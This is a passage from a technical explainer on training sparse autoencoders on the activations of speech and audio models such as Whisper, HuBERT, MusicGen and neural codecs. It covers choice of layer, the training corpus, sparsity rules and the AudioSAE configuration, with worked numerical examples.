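# Sparse autoencoders for finding interpretable features in speech and audio models

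## What a sparse autoencoder does with an audio model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. The larger network represents each moment of its input as a vector of several hundred numbers, which a person can't interpret by looking at them. The autoencoder rewrites that vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that people can name what many of these directions represent, such as a vowel, a burst of laughter or a musical instrument. The method comes from work on language models, and researchers have since applied it to networks that transcribe speech, compress audio, generate music and read text aloud. Almost all of the literature on these audio networks dates from 2025 and 2026.

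### From sound to vectors

Digital audio starts as a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings taken 16,000 times per second for most speech models. Some networks pass the waveform directly through convolutional layers, which are banks of small filters that slide along the signal. Others start from a mel-spectrogram, a grid with time on one axis and frequency bands on the other, where each cell holds the energy in one band at one moment. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching how finely human hearing distinguishes frequencies.

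Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, takes a spectrogram as input. The spectrogram has 80 bands on a logarithmic scale and passes through two convolutional layers before the transformer blocks, as *A comparative analysis between Conformer-Transducer, Whisper, and wav2vec2* (2023) describes. Whisper processes sound in 30-second windows. Each window's spectrogram has 3,000 columns, which the convolutions reduce to 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds of sound. Each of these time steps is called a frame.

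A transformer layer updates each frame's vector in two steps. Attention mixes in information from other frames, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each frame separately. The layer adds both results to the incoming vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The vector for one frame at one layer is an activation. In Whisper Tiny, the smallest Whisper model, each activation has 384 entries, and an hour of audio yields 180,000 activations per layer.

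Because of attention, an activation can hold information about more than its own 20 milliseconds of audio. Ellena Reid tested how much more on a short talk-show clip in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023), published on the forum LessWrong under the name EllenaR. Reid first limited each position in Whisper Tiny's encoder to attending to 75 neighbours on either side, or 1.5 seconds each way, instead of the usual 750. The transcript picked up errors but stayed recognisable; with 20 neighbours, it shrank to three words. Reid then replaced the first 50 vectors of the encoder's output, which cover one second of audio, with the vectors for padding. The transcript lost only its first two words. These results come from a single clip, but they support reading an activation as a description of sound close to its own frame.

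The usual score for a transcript is word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If Whisper's original 14-word transcript of Reid's clip is the reference, the two missing words give a WER of 2/14, or about 14%. WER can exceed 100% because insertions also count as errors. It is undefined for clips without speech, which have no reference words, so it can't be used to measure the text that Whisper sometimes outputs for silence or noise.

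### The models

OpenAI introduced Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). Its encoder turns the spectrogram into vectors, and its decoder generates the transcript from them, one piece of text at a time. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the web. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains that this supervision is called "weak" because nobody guarantees that the transcripts are accurate.

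HuBERT learns from audio without transcripts. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) sorted stretches of sound into clusters, then hid parts of the input and trained the network to predict the cluster labels of the hidden parts. WavLM follows the same principle with more training data and artificially overlapped speech. Neither model produces text by itself; engineers use both models' internal vectors as inputs for other tasks.

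A neural audio codec compresses a waveform into a short stream of discrete codes and rebuilds the sound from them. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on EnCodec, the best-known codec, and on DAC, Mimi and SpeechTokenizer. Codecs also matter for generating audio. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that audio is dense, so generators typically need a learned compression step before they can treat it as a sequence of tokens.

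MusicGen is a transformer that generates music by predicting audio tokens one step at a time. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) took activations from its small and large versions, which have 1,024 and 2,048 entries per activation, respectively. Each time step lasts about 20 milliseconds, which they call almost imperceptible as music.

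In many recent text-to-speech systems, a language model reads the text and emits speech tokens, which other components turn into sound. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) studies CosyVoice3, where text and speech tokens share one residual stream, so an activation may belong to a piece of text or to a slice of sound.

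### Why single neurons are hard to read

The established way to test what information an activation contains is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts a label researchers already have. In *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, Mariotte, Lebourdais and colleagues (2025) averaged HuBERT's vectors over each recording in VocalSet, which contains ten hours of exercises by 20 professional singers. They then trained probes on these averages to tell ten singing techniques apart. The probe on layer 3 was right 73.0% of the time and the one on layer 12 was right 59.8% of the time, so information about technique is easier to extract linearly from the early layer.

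A good probe score means that the information is there in a linearly readable form, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it. A probe can also find only what somebody thought to label. Singh and colleagues raise this objection because they wanted to learn which concepts a model encodes at all, not just whether it encodes the ones people already know.

The simplest method without labels is to take one neuron and listen to the sounds that activate it most. Reid did this with 10,000 two-second clips for the first 50 neurons of an MLP layer in the third of Whisper Tiny's four encoder blocks. Reid could match 40 of them to a sound, including "m" for neuron 0, "w" for neuron 7 and a microphone for neuron 38. But clips that activated a neuron less strongly sometimes contained different sounds. Neuron 1 responded to "sh", "ch" and "j" at different strengths, and neuron 3 to "c" and "g". A neuron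 that responds to several distinct things is called polysemantic.

Konstantine Sadov repeated the exercise a year later in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, a November 2024 post. Sadov confirmed the peaks but interpreted neuron 1 differently. The sounds in question all resemble "j", so a weaker response might just mean a less certain "j". Other observations troubled Sadov more. The most strongly negative values of neuron 0 also fell on "m", although one would expect them to signal its absence, and strong positive values of neuron 1 tended to come with negative ones just before and after. I think this evidence makes polysemanticity in Whisper's neurons likely but not certain, since it comes from a handful of neurons in the smallest model and two listeners who partly disagree.

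The problem is more basic in the residual stream, where nothing in the architecture makes any single coordinate meaningful. Layers read from and write to the stream through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole space, and rotate the maps to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

The common explanation for mixed neurons combines two ideas that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) present as hypotheses in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for many directions that are almost at right angles to one another. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation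 Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) likewise says only that networks "are believed to" represent more features than they have dimensions.

Superposition is the claim that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which is why an SAE usually has more features than the activation has entries. Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition, because a layer with two concepts in two dimensions would also have polysemantic neurons if the concepts lay at an angle to the axes.

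### Encoding, decoding and the error

Let x be an activation with d entries. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, write the two halves of the autoencoder as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that helps to set most of the results to zero. The output is f(x), a vector with m entries, where m is usually several times d. The decoder multiplies each entry by its column of the second matrix and adds the results. A feature is one entry of f(x) together with its column, whether or not anyone can interpret it. All the columns together are the dictionary, and m divided by d is the expansion factor. In the main experiments of *AudioSAE*, on HuBERT-base and Whisper-small, d is 768 and the expansion factor is 8, so the dictionary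 has 6,144 directions, about 50 of which are used in each reconstruction.

Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make the reconstruction error small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

Minimizing reconstruction error is not enough to determine which features to use. When the dictionary has more directions than x has dimensions, infinitely many sums generally give the same x, and most of them use a large part of the dictionary. Sparse autoencoders therefore also favor sums that use few directions. Templeton and colleagues do this by adding a penalty on the size of the feature values to the loss. Most of the audio work instead fixes the number of active features, k, by keeping only the largest values, with the limit applied either to each input (TopK) or across a whole batch (BatchTopK).

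Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few of the things a model can represent are present at any one moment. This is plausible for a single voice saying one phoneme at a time, but it may not hold for every audio representation. Aparin and colleagues also experimented with EnCodec but left it out of their paper because the latent space they obtained was not sparse enough.

In a two-dimensional toy example, three features have the unit directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder has k = 1 and no biases, and its encoder is the transpose of its decoder, so each score is the dot product of the activation with one feature's direction. For x = (0.1, 1.9), the third score is −0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.46.

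| Activation | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Feature kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1.9) | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.46 | 2 | (0, 1.9) | 0.01 |
| (−1.2, 1.6) | −1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3 | (−1.2, 1.6) | 0 |

The first activation is almost entirely feature 2, and the autoencoder keeps that feature and loses the remaining 0.1. The second activation is exactly twice the direction of feature 3. The second coordinate, a "neuron" in this small network, is 1.9 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, so it hardly distinguishes the two activations, but the sparse code represents them with different features.

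Overlapping feature directions can cause errors. Feature 3 scored 1.46 on the first activation, although it was not part of that activation, because its direction overlaps with that of feature 2. If k had been 2, the autoencoder would have kept both features, counted the overlap twice, and returned (−0.876, 3.068), with a squared error of about 2.32. A trained encoder has its own weights and biases and can learn to correct for some of this error.

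Training a sparse autoencoder uses no labels and does not reward features for making sense to people. Sparsity encourages each feature to represent one concept but does not guarantee it. Naming the features is a separate step after training.

Audio studies also differ in what they use as the input x. Mariotte and colleagues average the frames of a recording and encode one vector per recording, as did the codec study of March 2026. Its sequel of September 2026 encodes every frame independently. A feature from an averaged vector can describe a singer's technique or an accent, but it cannot show when a sound occurred.

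### From language models to audio

Aparin and colleagues credit Lee Sharkey and co-workers with introducing the idea for neural networks of this kind. In September 2023 Cunningham and colleagues reported interpretable directions in small language models, and soon afterwards Anthropic did the same for a one-layer transformer. It was unclear whether the method would work in a large model until May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Also in 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI brought in the TopK rule that most audio studies now use.

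Researchers applied SAEs to audio earlier than the formal literature suggests. Reid published a post on 24 September 2023, three days after the Cunningham paper appeared on the same forum. In that project, which Sharkey supervised, Reid looked at neurons and also trained SAEs on the residual stream of Whisper Tiny, finding features for "r", "n", "p" and "l". The post includes six examples but no count of how many features were as clear.

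Sadov's first SAE on Whisper Tiny had only 200 features, fewer than the layer's 384 dimensions, and they tended to respond to groups of similar sounds. Turning down a "th" feature removed "th" from several places in a transcript. On Whisper large-v3, the largest model of the family, Sadov found a feature for pauses where one would expect a comma, and multiplying it by 100 filled the transcript with commas. Another SAE, trained on general audio, had features for laughter, coughing and keyboard clatter, which are not needed for transcription. These findings all come from inspecting examples by hand, without error rates or controls, and the two steering results come from a single recording.

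Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani's *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, submitted on 31 January 2025, applied SAEs to the output of Titanet, a network that condenses an utterance into one vector describing the speaker. Singh and colleagues later called their MusicGen work the first application of SAEs in audio, to their knowledge, but it came four months after the Titanet paper and 20 months after work described in forum posts. It does seem to be the first application to a music generator.

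In September 2025, Mariotte and colleagues claimed, more narrowly, to have trained the first TopK SAEs on *self-supervised* audio models. The earlier work described here does not contradict this, because Sadov had used TopK on Whisper, which learns from transcripts. Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features*, trained an SAE on the final MLP layer of HuBERT. *AudioSAE*, published in early 2026, named the MusicGen paper as the only prior work in audio, apart from a passing mention of informal Whisper analyses, and so overlooked at least three papers. Its novelty is its scale, with SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base, trained on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sound. The codec study followed in March 2026 and the one on CosyVoice3 in June.

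## Choosing the layer and the audio to collect activations from

Researchers training a sparse autoencoder have to choose which layer to record activations from, whether to keep single frames or average over a recording, and what audio to run through the model. The autoencoder learns only from these activations, so it won't learn a feature that the choices exclude, however well the training goes.

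### Which layer to record

One way to choose is to let a linear probe decide, which was the purpose of the singing-technique probes in *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*. Mariotte and colleagues trained one on every layer of four models. Besides HuBERT and WavLM, they used AST, which tags sounds from patches of a spectrogram, and MERT, a self-supervised model for music. They then trained SAEs on two layers of each model, with these probe accuracies on the test recordings:

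| Model | Earlier layer | Later layer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 72.5% (layer 1) | 55.0% (layer 12) | −17.5 |
| HuBERT | 73.0% (layer 3) | 59.8% (layer 12) | −13.2 |
| AST | 81.8% (layer 6) | 82.0% (layer 12) | +0.2 |
| MERT | 72.5% (layer 4) | 76.2% (layer 7) | +3.7 |

Probe accuracy barely helps in choosing a layer for AST. It is stable from layer 3 to layer 12, and the gap between layers 6 and 12 is about one recording in a test set of 400. For WavLM the gap is 17.5 points, or 70 recordings, so the early layer is clearly the better place to look for singing technique.

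A layer chosen because a probe predicts one property well from it may be the wrong place to look for other properties. Mariotte and colleagues kept layer 12 of WavLM and HuBERT as a control. SAE features from the early layers predicted pitch well, but information about formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish one vowel from another, emerged only in layer 12. A team that kept only the layers with the best probe scores would have seen little of the formants and might have concluded that the models barely represent them. Selection by probe also makes some later results less surprising, such as finding features that separate singing techniques in a layer chosen because singing technique is easy to read there.

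A different task can favor later layers. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues trained classifiers on every layer of Whisper's encoder to predict which clips without speech would lead the model to invent a transcript. The classifiers improved with depth, so they intervened mainly on the last layers. Whisper and HuBERT differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the result does show how much the best layer depends on the question.

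In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues trained an SAE on every encoder layer, in parallel and on identical data, so they didn't have to choose one layer. Their released collection covers 112 layers of five HuBERT and Whisper models. Training on every layer takes more computation, since one SAE for a 768-dimensional layer has about 9.4 million weights, and far more effort afterwards, because the 12 layers of HuBERT-base alone yield 73,728 features to examine. But it can find features that appear in only some layers. For example, single features that detect laughter turned up in layers 1 to 6 of HuBERT and in layers 1, 6 and 9 of Whisper-small, so an SAE on layer 12 alone would have missed them in both models.

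As a compromise, Singh and colleagues chose five layers spread across the depth of each MusicGen model: layers 2, 6, 12, 18 and 22 of the small version, and 2, 12, 24, 36 and 46 of the large one. This approach needs no labels and favours no task, but it doesn't show what happens between the chosen layers.

In a codec, activations can be collected before or after the quantiser, which replaces each vector from the encoder with entries from a fixed set of codes. Aparin and colleagues tried the last layer of EnCodec's encoder, before quantisation, but abandoned it after finding that the number of features that ever activated was at most about the dimension of the activation. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* instead uses the vectors after quantisation, which the codec's decoder turns back into sound.

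### Single frames or one average per recording

Each training example can be a single frame, as in *AudioSAE*, or an average over a recording. Mariotte and colleagues average because they were not trying to explain how the sound changes over time, and the March 2026 codec study averages because an accent is spread over the whole utterance.

Consider what an average does to a short event. Half a second of laughter fills 25 of the 1,500 frames in a 30-second Whisper clip. Suppose that the direction for laughter has a strength of 6 in those 25 frames and 0 elsewhere, while the direction for the speaker's voice has a strength of 1 throughout. In a laughing frame, laughter is six times as strong as the voice. In the average over the clip, its strength is

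$$\frac{25 \times 6}{1500} = 0.1$$

and the voice still has a strength of 1. An autoencoder that keeps only the strongest features will probably drop the laugh. If it does keep it, nobody can tell the result apart from very faint laughter that lasts for the whole clip.

Averaged vectors also fit poorly with the assumption that few things are present at once. A single frame usually contains one phoneme, but 30 seconds of speech contain most of the phonemes in the language, and the average mixes them all. Mariotte and colleagues let between 20 and 512 of their 2,048 features be active on each averaged vector, whereas *AudioSAE* uses about 50 of 6,144 on each frame. Averaging also leaves much less data to train on. Ten hours of singing give 1.8 million frames in HuBERT, but only one averaged vector per recording.

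Averaging activations over time is reasonable for a property that holds for a whole recording, such as an accent, and it removes a lot of irrelevant variation. It doesn't work when researchers want to hear what a feature does, because a codec's decoder needs a vector for every time step to rebuild a waveform. The September 2026 sequel to the codec study, which changes features and then decodes the result, trains on each frame independently.

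Researchers who need one description per clip can also encode the frames first and then summarise the feature values. Aparin and colleagues use the maximum over time for their clip-level analyses, which keeps the laugh in the example at 6. The hallucination study averages only the non-zero values, which also gives 6 but discards duration, so a feature active for one frame can look the same as one active for 30 seconds. Singh and colleagues rank music clips for a feature by the plain mean over time, which gives 0.1 again. But they trained on single time steps, so the laugh could still have got its own feature.

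### Why the mix of recordings matters

*AudioSAE* has the most carefully documented corpus in this literature. Aparin and colleagues combined 14 training datasets and gave each a weight that controls how often its recordings enter the training data. LibriHeavy, with 50,000 hours of speech, got a weight of 0.1. MTG-Jamendo, with 3,777 hours of music, got 2, and several small collections of sound effects and noise got 5. Multiplying hours by weights gives the share of each type of audio in an average batch:

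| Type of audio | Hours available | Share of hours | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 51,029 | 91% | 39% |
| Music | 3,777 | 7% | 46% |
| Noise and other sounds | 977 | 2% | 15% |

The paper rounds the last column to 40%, 45% and 15%. Each SAE was trained on only a sample of this audio. The 200,000 training steps used 2,500 vectors each, for a total of 500 million vectors, or just under 2,800 hours of audio.

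The weights matter because the training loss is an average over frames. A feature that is useful on a fraction p of the frames, and lowers the squared error on each of them by e, lowers the average loss by about p × e. A laughter feature that is useful on one frame in 10,000, with e = 36, lowers it by 0.0036. A vowel feature that is useful on 5% of frames, with e = 1, lowers it by 0.05, almost 14 times as much. Because the dictionary has a limited size, training tends to fill it with features for common sounds, even when a rare sound is very distinct. Sampling recordings with laughter ten times as often would raise the laughter feature's reduction to 0.036. If a sound never occurs in the corpus, no feature will form for it except by accident.

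A small dataset can make up little of a batch even when its weight is high. Four small datasets of emotional and expressive speech have weights between 3 and 6 but make up only about 2% of a batch, while LibriHeavy alone makes up 31%.

The mix of training audio also affects what can be concluded from feature counts. Aparin and colleagues report that at the level of whole clips, Whisper-small has more features that specialise in music than in speech, which is odd for a speech recogniser. But nearly half of the SAEs' training frames were music, so the count may reflect the corpus as much as Whisper. Their comparison between Whisper and HuBERT is safer, since both sets of SAEs were trained on the same mix.

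The hallucination study provides some direct evidence of what happens outside the corpus. It replaced Whisper's activations with reconstructions from the *AudioSAE* dictionaries, without steering. On the Chinese part of FLEURS, a multilingual speech dataset, Whisper-small's character error rate (WER computed on characters instead of words) rose from 21.96% to 30.43%, averaged over layers. On the English part, WER fell slightly, from 9.60% to 8.81%. Aparin, Popov and colleagues think the Chinese error rate probably rose because the SAEs had no Chinese speech in training.

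The Whisper-small result is consistent with Chinese being missing from the corpus, but that can't fully explain the result for Whisper large-v3. In the larger model, the same replacement roughly doubled the error rate for both Chinese (from 9.29% to 19.09%) and English (from 5.75% to 11.55%), even though the corpus included English. The reconstruction may be too coarse for that model.

The limits of a corpus are easier to see when it is narrow. Mariotte and colleagues trained their SAEs only on the singing in VocalSet, so the dictionaries describe how HuBERT represents differences between singers, but can't show how it represents a cough or a conversation. Singh and colleagues used about 160,000 music clips, most of them around ten seconds long. They chose this collection over a well-known alternative because they found it more varied in style and better in quality.

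Aparin and colleagues also altered some of the audio while training. They added noise with a probability of 5% and music with a probability of 2.5%, at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) between 0 and 20 decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\mathrm{signal}}}{P_{\mathrm{noise}}}$$

P is the power of each sound. At 0 decibels the original and the added sound are equally powerful, and at 20 decibels the original has 100 times the power. These mixtures give the SAE frames in which speech and noise occur together, so it can learn to represent one in the presence of the other. With such low probabilities, though, more than 90% of the recordings remain unchanged.

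### Shuffling, scaling and padding

Neighbouring frames are very similar, and a batch of 2,500 consecutive ones covers just 50 seconds. It might contain only one speaker in one room, and the SAE would adjust to that speaker and then to the next. *AudioSAE* therefore draws each training batch at random from the unused vectors in a buffer. The buffer holds 100 batches, or 250,000 vectors, which cover about 83 minutes of audio. To fill it, the training program picks a dataset at random, with a probability that depends on its weight and size, picks a recording from it, and runs the model on that recording. Saving all the vectors before training would take about 1.5 terabytes per layer at four bytes per number.

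Activations also differ in size from layer to layer, which makes errors hard to compare. Aparin and colleagues scale their inputs to unit norm, or a length of 1. If each vector is scaled separately, (3, 4) is divided by its length of 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Every frame then counts equally in the loss, so a few very long vectors can't dominate it. However, (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) become identical, so the SAE can't represent anything the model encodes only in length, and anyone who puts a reconstruction back into the model has to restore the original length. Dividing all vectors by one constant, such as their average length, would keep these differences but leave long vectors with more influence.

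Both codec studies address a different problem, an offset that all activations share. Their SAEs subtract a learned vector before encoding and add it back after decoding, so the features only need to represent how each activation differs from that offset. Mariotte and colleagues' decoder has no such term, so some of its active features must reconstruct whatever their averaged vectors have in common.

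Whisper pads short clips to 30 seconds, so a three-second clip produces 150 frames of sound and 1,350 frames of padding. If researchers keep all of them, 90% of the vectors from that clip represent padding, and the clip's average is mostly padding too. However, *NPUsper* (2026), a study of running Whisper on phones, found that the model hallucinates more often on short clips if the padding is left out of the input, and attributes this to Whisper's training on fixed 30-second segments. The activations from unpadded clips might therefore be unusual.

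A safer method is to pad the input and discard the padded frames afterwards. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026), which compares Whisper with recordings from electrodes on the brain, keeps only the encoder steps that correspond to real audio, such as 110 steps for a 2.2-second segment. The code that Aparin and colleagues released for *AudioSAE* leaves out training, so it is harder to tell how they handled padding there. The frame counts from one of their later tests are ambiguous, because 500 LibriSpeech recordings produced 749,450 frames, almost a full window each, while 500 sound-effect clips produced 74,700, or about three seconds each.

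Deleting quiet frames within a recording would save computation, but some features depend on them. HuBERT has features for the beginning and end of speech, and Sadov's comma feature in Whisper responded to pauses. Whisper's hallucinations also occur on audio without speech, so a corpus without such audio would be a poor basis for studying them.

### Models that also take text

Generators often take text as well as sound, so researchers have to decide whether to include text when collecting activations. Singh and colleagues ran music through MusicGen without a text prompt because they wanted to see how the model organises music by itself and considered the available captions too sparse and noisy for a reliable analysis. When they later steered the model, however, they used the prompt "Simple melody", a condition absent from the SAEs' training.

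CosyVoice3's input has to include text, because the text specifies what the model should say. For *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin and colleagues trained on about 250 million tokens from Emilia, a multilingual speech dataset. Speech takes up 25 tokens per second, so a ten-second utterance has 250 speech positions and typically only a few dozen text positions. The team recorded where the text ended and the speech began in each sequence, and excluded padding from the analysis. They classified a feature as audio if at least 80% of its 20 strongest activations were on speech positions, as text if at most 20% were, and as mixed otherwise.

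| Layer | Audio features | Text features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.1% | 12.3% | 42.6% |
| 20 | 74.3% | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| 23 (last) | 14.3% | 83.1% | 2.6% |

Layer 20 is thus a poor choice for finding features that link a written word to its sound, although the paper studies it in most detail. The last row is harder to interpret. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that the final layer moves back towards representing text, but they also note that the sequences they examined there were much shorter and consisted largely of text positions. The jump to 83.1% could therefore come from the positions they collected and not from the model.

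## Training the sparse autoencoder

Once the buffer holds shuffled activations, researchers train the SAE with a short loop. The weights of the audio model stay fixed throughout.

### The training loop

1. Draw a batch of activations at random from the buffer.
2. Compute one score per feature with the encoder's matrix and bias.
3. Apply a sparsity rule that sets most of the scores to zero. The scores that remain are the feature values.
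4. Decode the feature values into reconstructions.
5. Compute the loss, which is the squared error averaged over the batch, plus any penalty or auxiliary term.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss and change the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers it.
7. In some studies, rescale every decoder column to a length of 1.
8. If the method includes a remedy for inactive features, record which features were active and apply it.
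9. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, usually with smaller weight changes towards the end.

The two-dimensional example from the first section shows what step 6 does. For the activation (0.1, 1.9), the autoencoder kept feature 2 with a value of 1.9 and left an error of (0.1, 0). The gradient of the squared error for that feature's decoder column is

$$-2 f_2 (x - \hat{x}) = -2 \times 1.9 \times (0.1,\ 0) = (-0.38,\ 0)$$

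With a step size of 0.01, plain gradient descent moves the column from (0, 1) to (0.0038, 1), slightly closer to the activation. The columns of features 1 and 3 don't move, because their values were zero. An SAE therefore learns only through the features that pass the sparsity rule.

Without step 7, halving a feature's values and doubling its column would give the same reconstruction, so the size of either would mean little by itself. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, trained SAEs on the music models MuQ and MusicFM and rescaled the columns after every update, partly so they could compare directions afterwards.

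### Ways to force sparsity

The oldest rule in use here adds a penalty to the loss. Singh and colleagues give it as the usual objective, although they trained their own SAEs differently:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$$

The sum of absolute values is the L1 norm of the feature vector, and λ sets its weight in the loss. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, but researchers can't directly set how many are active. They have to train with several values of λ and count the active features each time.

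The L1 penalty also makes the remaining features too weak, a problem known as shrinkage. Suppose that an activation is exactly *a* times the direction of one feature. The loss for a feature value f is then (a − f)² + λf, and its minimum is at

$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a feature with a true strength of 2 gets a value of 1.8, which is 10% too low. A feature with a strength of 0.3 gets 0.1 and loses two thirds of its strength. The only way to shrink features less is to lower λ, which lets more of them through.

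TopK avoids this by limiting the number of features instead of their size. If z is the vector of scores from the encoder,

$$f_j = \begin{cases} \max(z_j, 0) & \text{if } z_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest scores} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Lin and Xia chose TopK, which they say addresses shrinkage. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) gives another reason for not using L1, which in preliminary experiments led to more trouble with features that never activated.

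TopK's drawback is that every frame gets the same number of features, whether it contains near silence or somebody laughing over music. BatchTopK sets the limit for the whole batch. It puts the scores of all B activations in one list and keeps the k × B largest. In this made-up example, k is 2 and there are three frames, so BatchTopK keeps the six largest scores:

| Frame | Scores | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
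|---|---|---|---|
| Near silence | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.2 | none |
| Vowel | 3.0, 1.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 3.0, 1.1 | 3.0, 1.1 |
| Laughter over music | 2.8, 2.5, 1.9, 1.6 | 2.8, 2.5 | all four |

Both rules keep six scores in total, but BatchTopK spends them where they reduce the error most.

JumpReLU gives every feature its own threshold, θ_j, which the SAE learns during training:

$$f_j = \begin{cases} z_j & \text{if } z_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

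A score above the threshold passes through at full size, so the thresholding rule itself causes no shrinkage. However, it is harder to train because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the output unchanged, so the ordinary gradient for the thresholds is zero almost everywhere. Training requires an approximate gradient and a separate penalty on the number of active features.

Aparin and colleagues tried TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU for *AudioSAE* and found that BatchTopK gave slightly better reconstruction and sparsity. They call this analysis preliminary, so it's a weak reason to prefer BatchTopK for other models. Most of the audio studies use plain TopK.

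### Using BatchTopK after training

The batch rule causes a problem when researchers use the finished SAE to describe a recording, because the features kept for one frame depend on the other frames. When Aparin and colleagues compared features between SAEs, they kept the 50 × n largest of the 6,144 × n feature values for a recording with n frames.

The number of active features in the table's near-silent frame depends on which other frames appear with it, even though its 20 milliseconds of sound stay the same. With the other two frames, it has none. With only the vowel, it would have one, because the four largest scores are then 3.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.4. By itself, it would have two, because n is 1 and the rule keeps the two largest scores.

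Whisper's padding could make this effect large. If the 1,350 padded frames of a three-second clip count towards n, the rule keeps 50 × 1,500, or 75,000, values. If the padding also gets low scores, most of those values go to the 150 frames of sound, which could then average up to 500 active features instead of 50. Weak features would appear in the short clip but not in a long one. A text-to-speech model has the opposite problem during generation because it produces one token at a time, so n is 1 and the batch rule becomes plain TopK.

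A fixed threshold avoids the dependence. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of language models, trains with BatchTopK and then switches to

$$f_{ij} = \begin{cases} \tilde{f}_{ij} & \text{if } \tilde{f}_{ij} > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where f̃ is the value before selection, i is the activation and j the feature. The threshold θ comes from the values that the batch rule kept during training. In the example, θ = 1 gives the same selection as BatchTopK, and it gives that selection whichever other frames are present. The result has the form of JumpReLU with one threshold for all features. The number of active features is no longer fixed, however. On audio unlike the training data, the average may be well above or below k, so researchers need to measure it.

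### AudioSAE's configuration in numbers

Each of the main SAEs in *AudioSAE* covers one layer of HuBERT-base or Whisper-small:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 8 × 768 | 6,144 |
| Share of features active per frame | 50 / 6,144 | 0.8% on average |
| Parameters | 2 × 768 × 6,144 + 6,144 + 768 | 9,444,096 |
| Training activations | 200,000 steps × 2,500 | 500 million |
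| Audio | 500 million / 50 per second | about 2,780 hours |
| Times an average feature is active | 500 million × 50 / 6,144 | about 4.1 million |

The last row is only an average. Some features are active far more often and others never.

Aparin and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. The learning rate, which sets the overall step size, was 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the first 160,000 steps and then fell linearly to zero over the last 40,000. In a column of length 1 with 768 entries, a typical entry is about 0.036. Adam's steps are roughly as large as the learning rate, so about 180 steps in the same direction could create or erase such an entry. Lowering the rate at the end lets the weights settle, because at 2 × 10⁻⁴ they keep moving with every batch.

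The paper lists a "sparsity coefficient" that rises over the first 10,000 steps, but BatchTopK has no such coefficient, and the loss contains only the reconstruction error. The setting may come from a variant the team rejected. Anyone reproducing the work with BatchTopK can probably ignore it.

Aparin and colleagues compared the final SAEs with those from halfway through training, which gives some idea of whether 200,000 steps are enough. They counted two features as matching if both were active on more than half of the LibriSpeech frames where either was active. In layer 12, 4,340 of the 6,144 features matched for HuBERT and 4,650 for Whisper. In layer 1, only 1,532 matched for HuBERT and 1,277 for Whisper. The early-layer dictionaries may still have been changing in the second half of training, but inactive features could also explain part of the low count, since a feature that is never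 active on LibriSpeech can't match anything.

### Published settings

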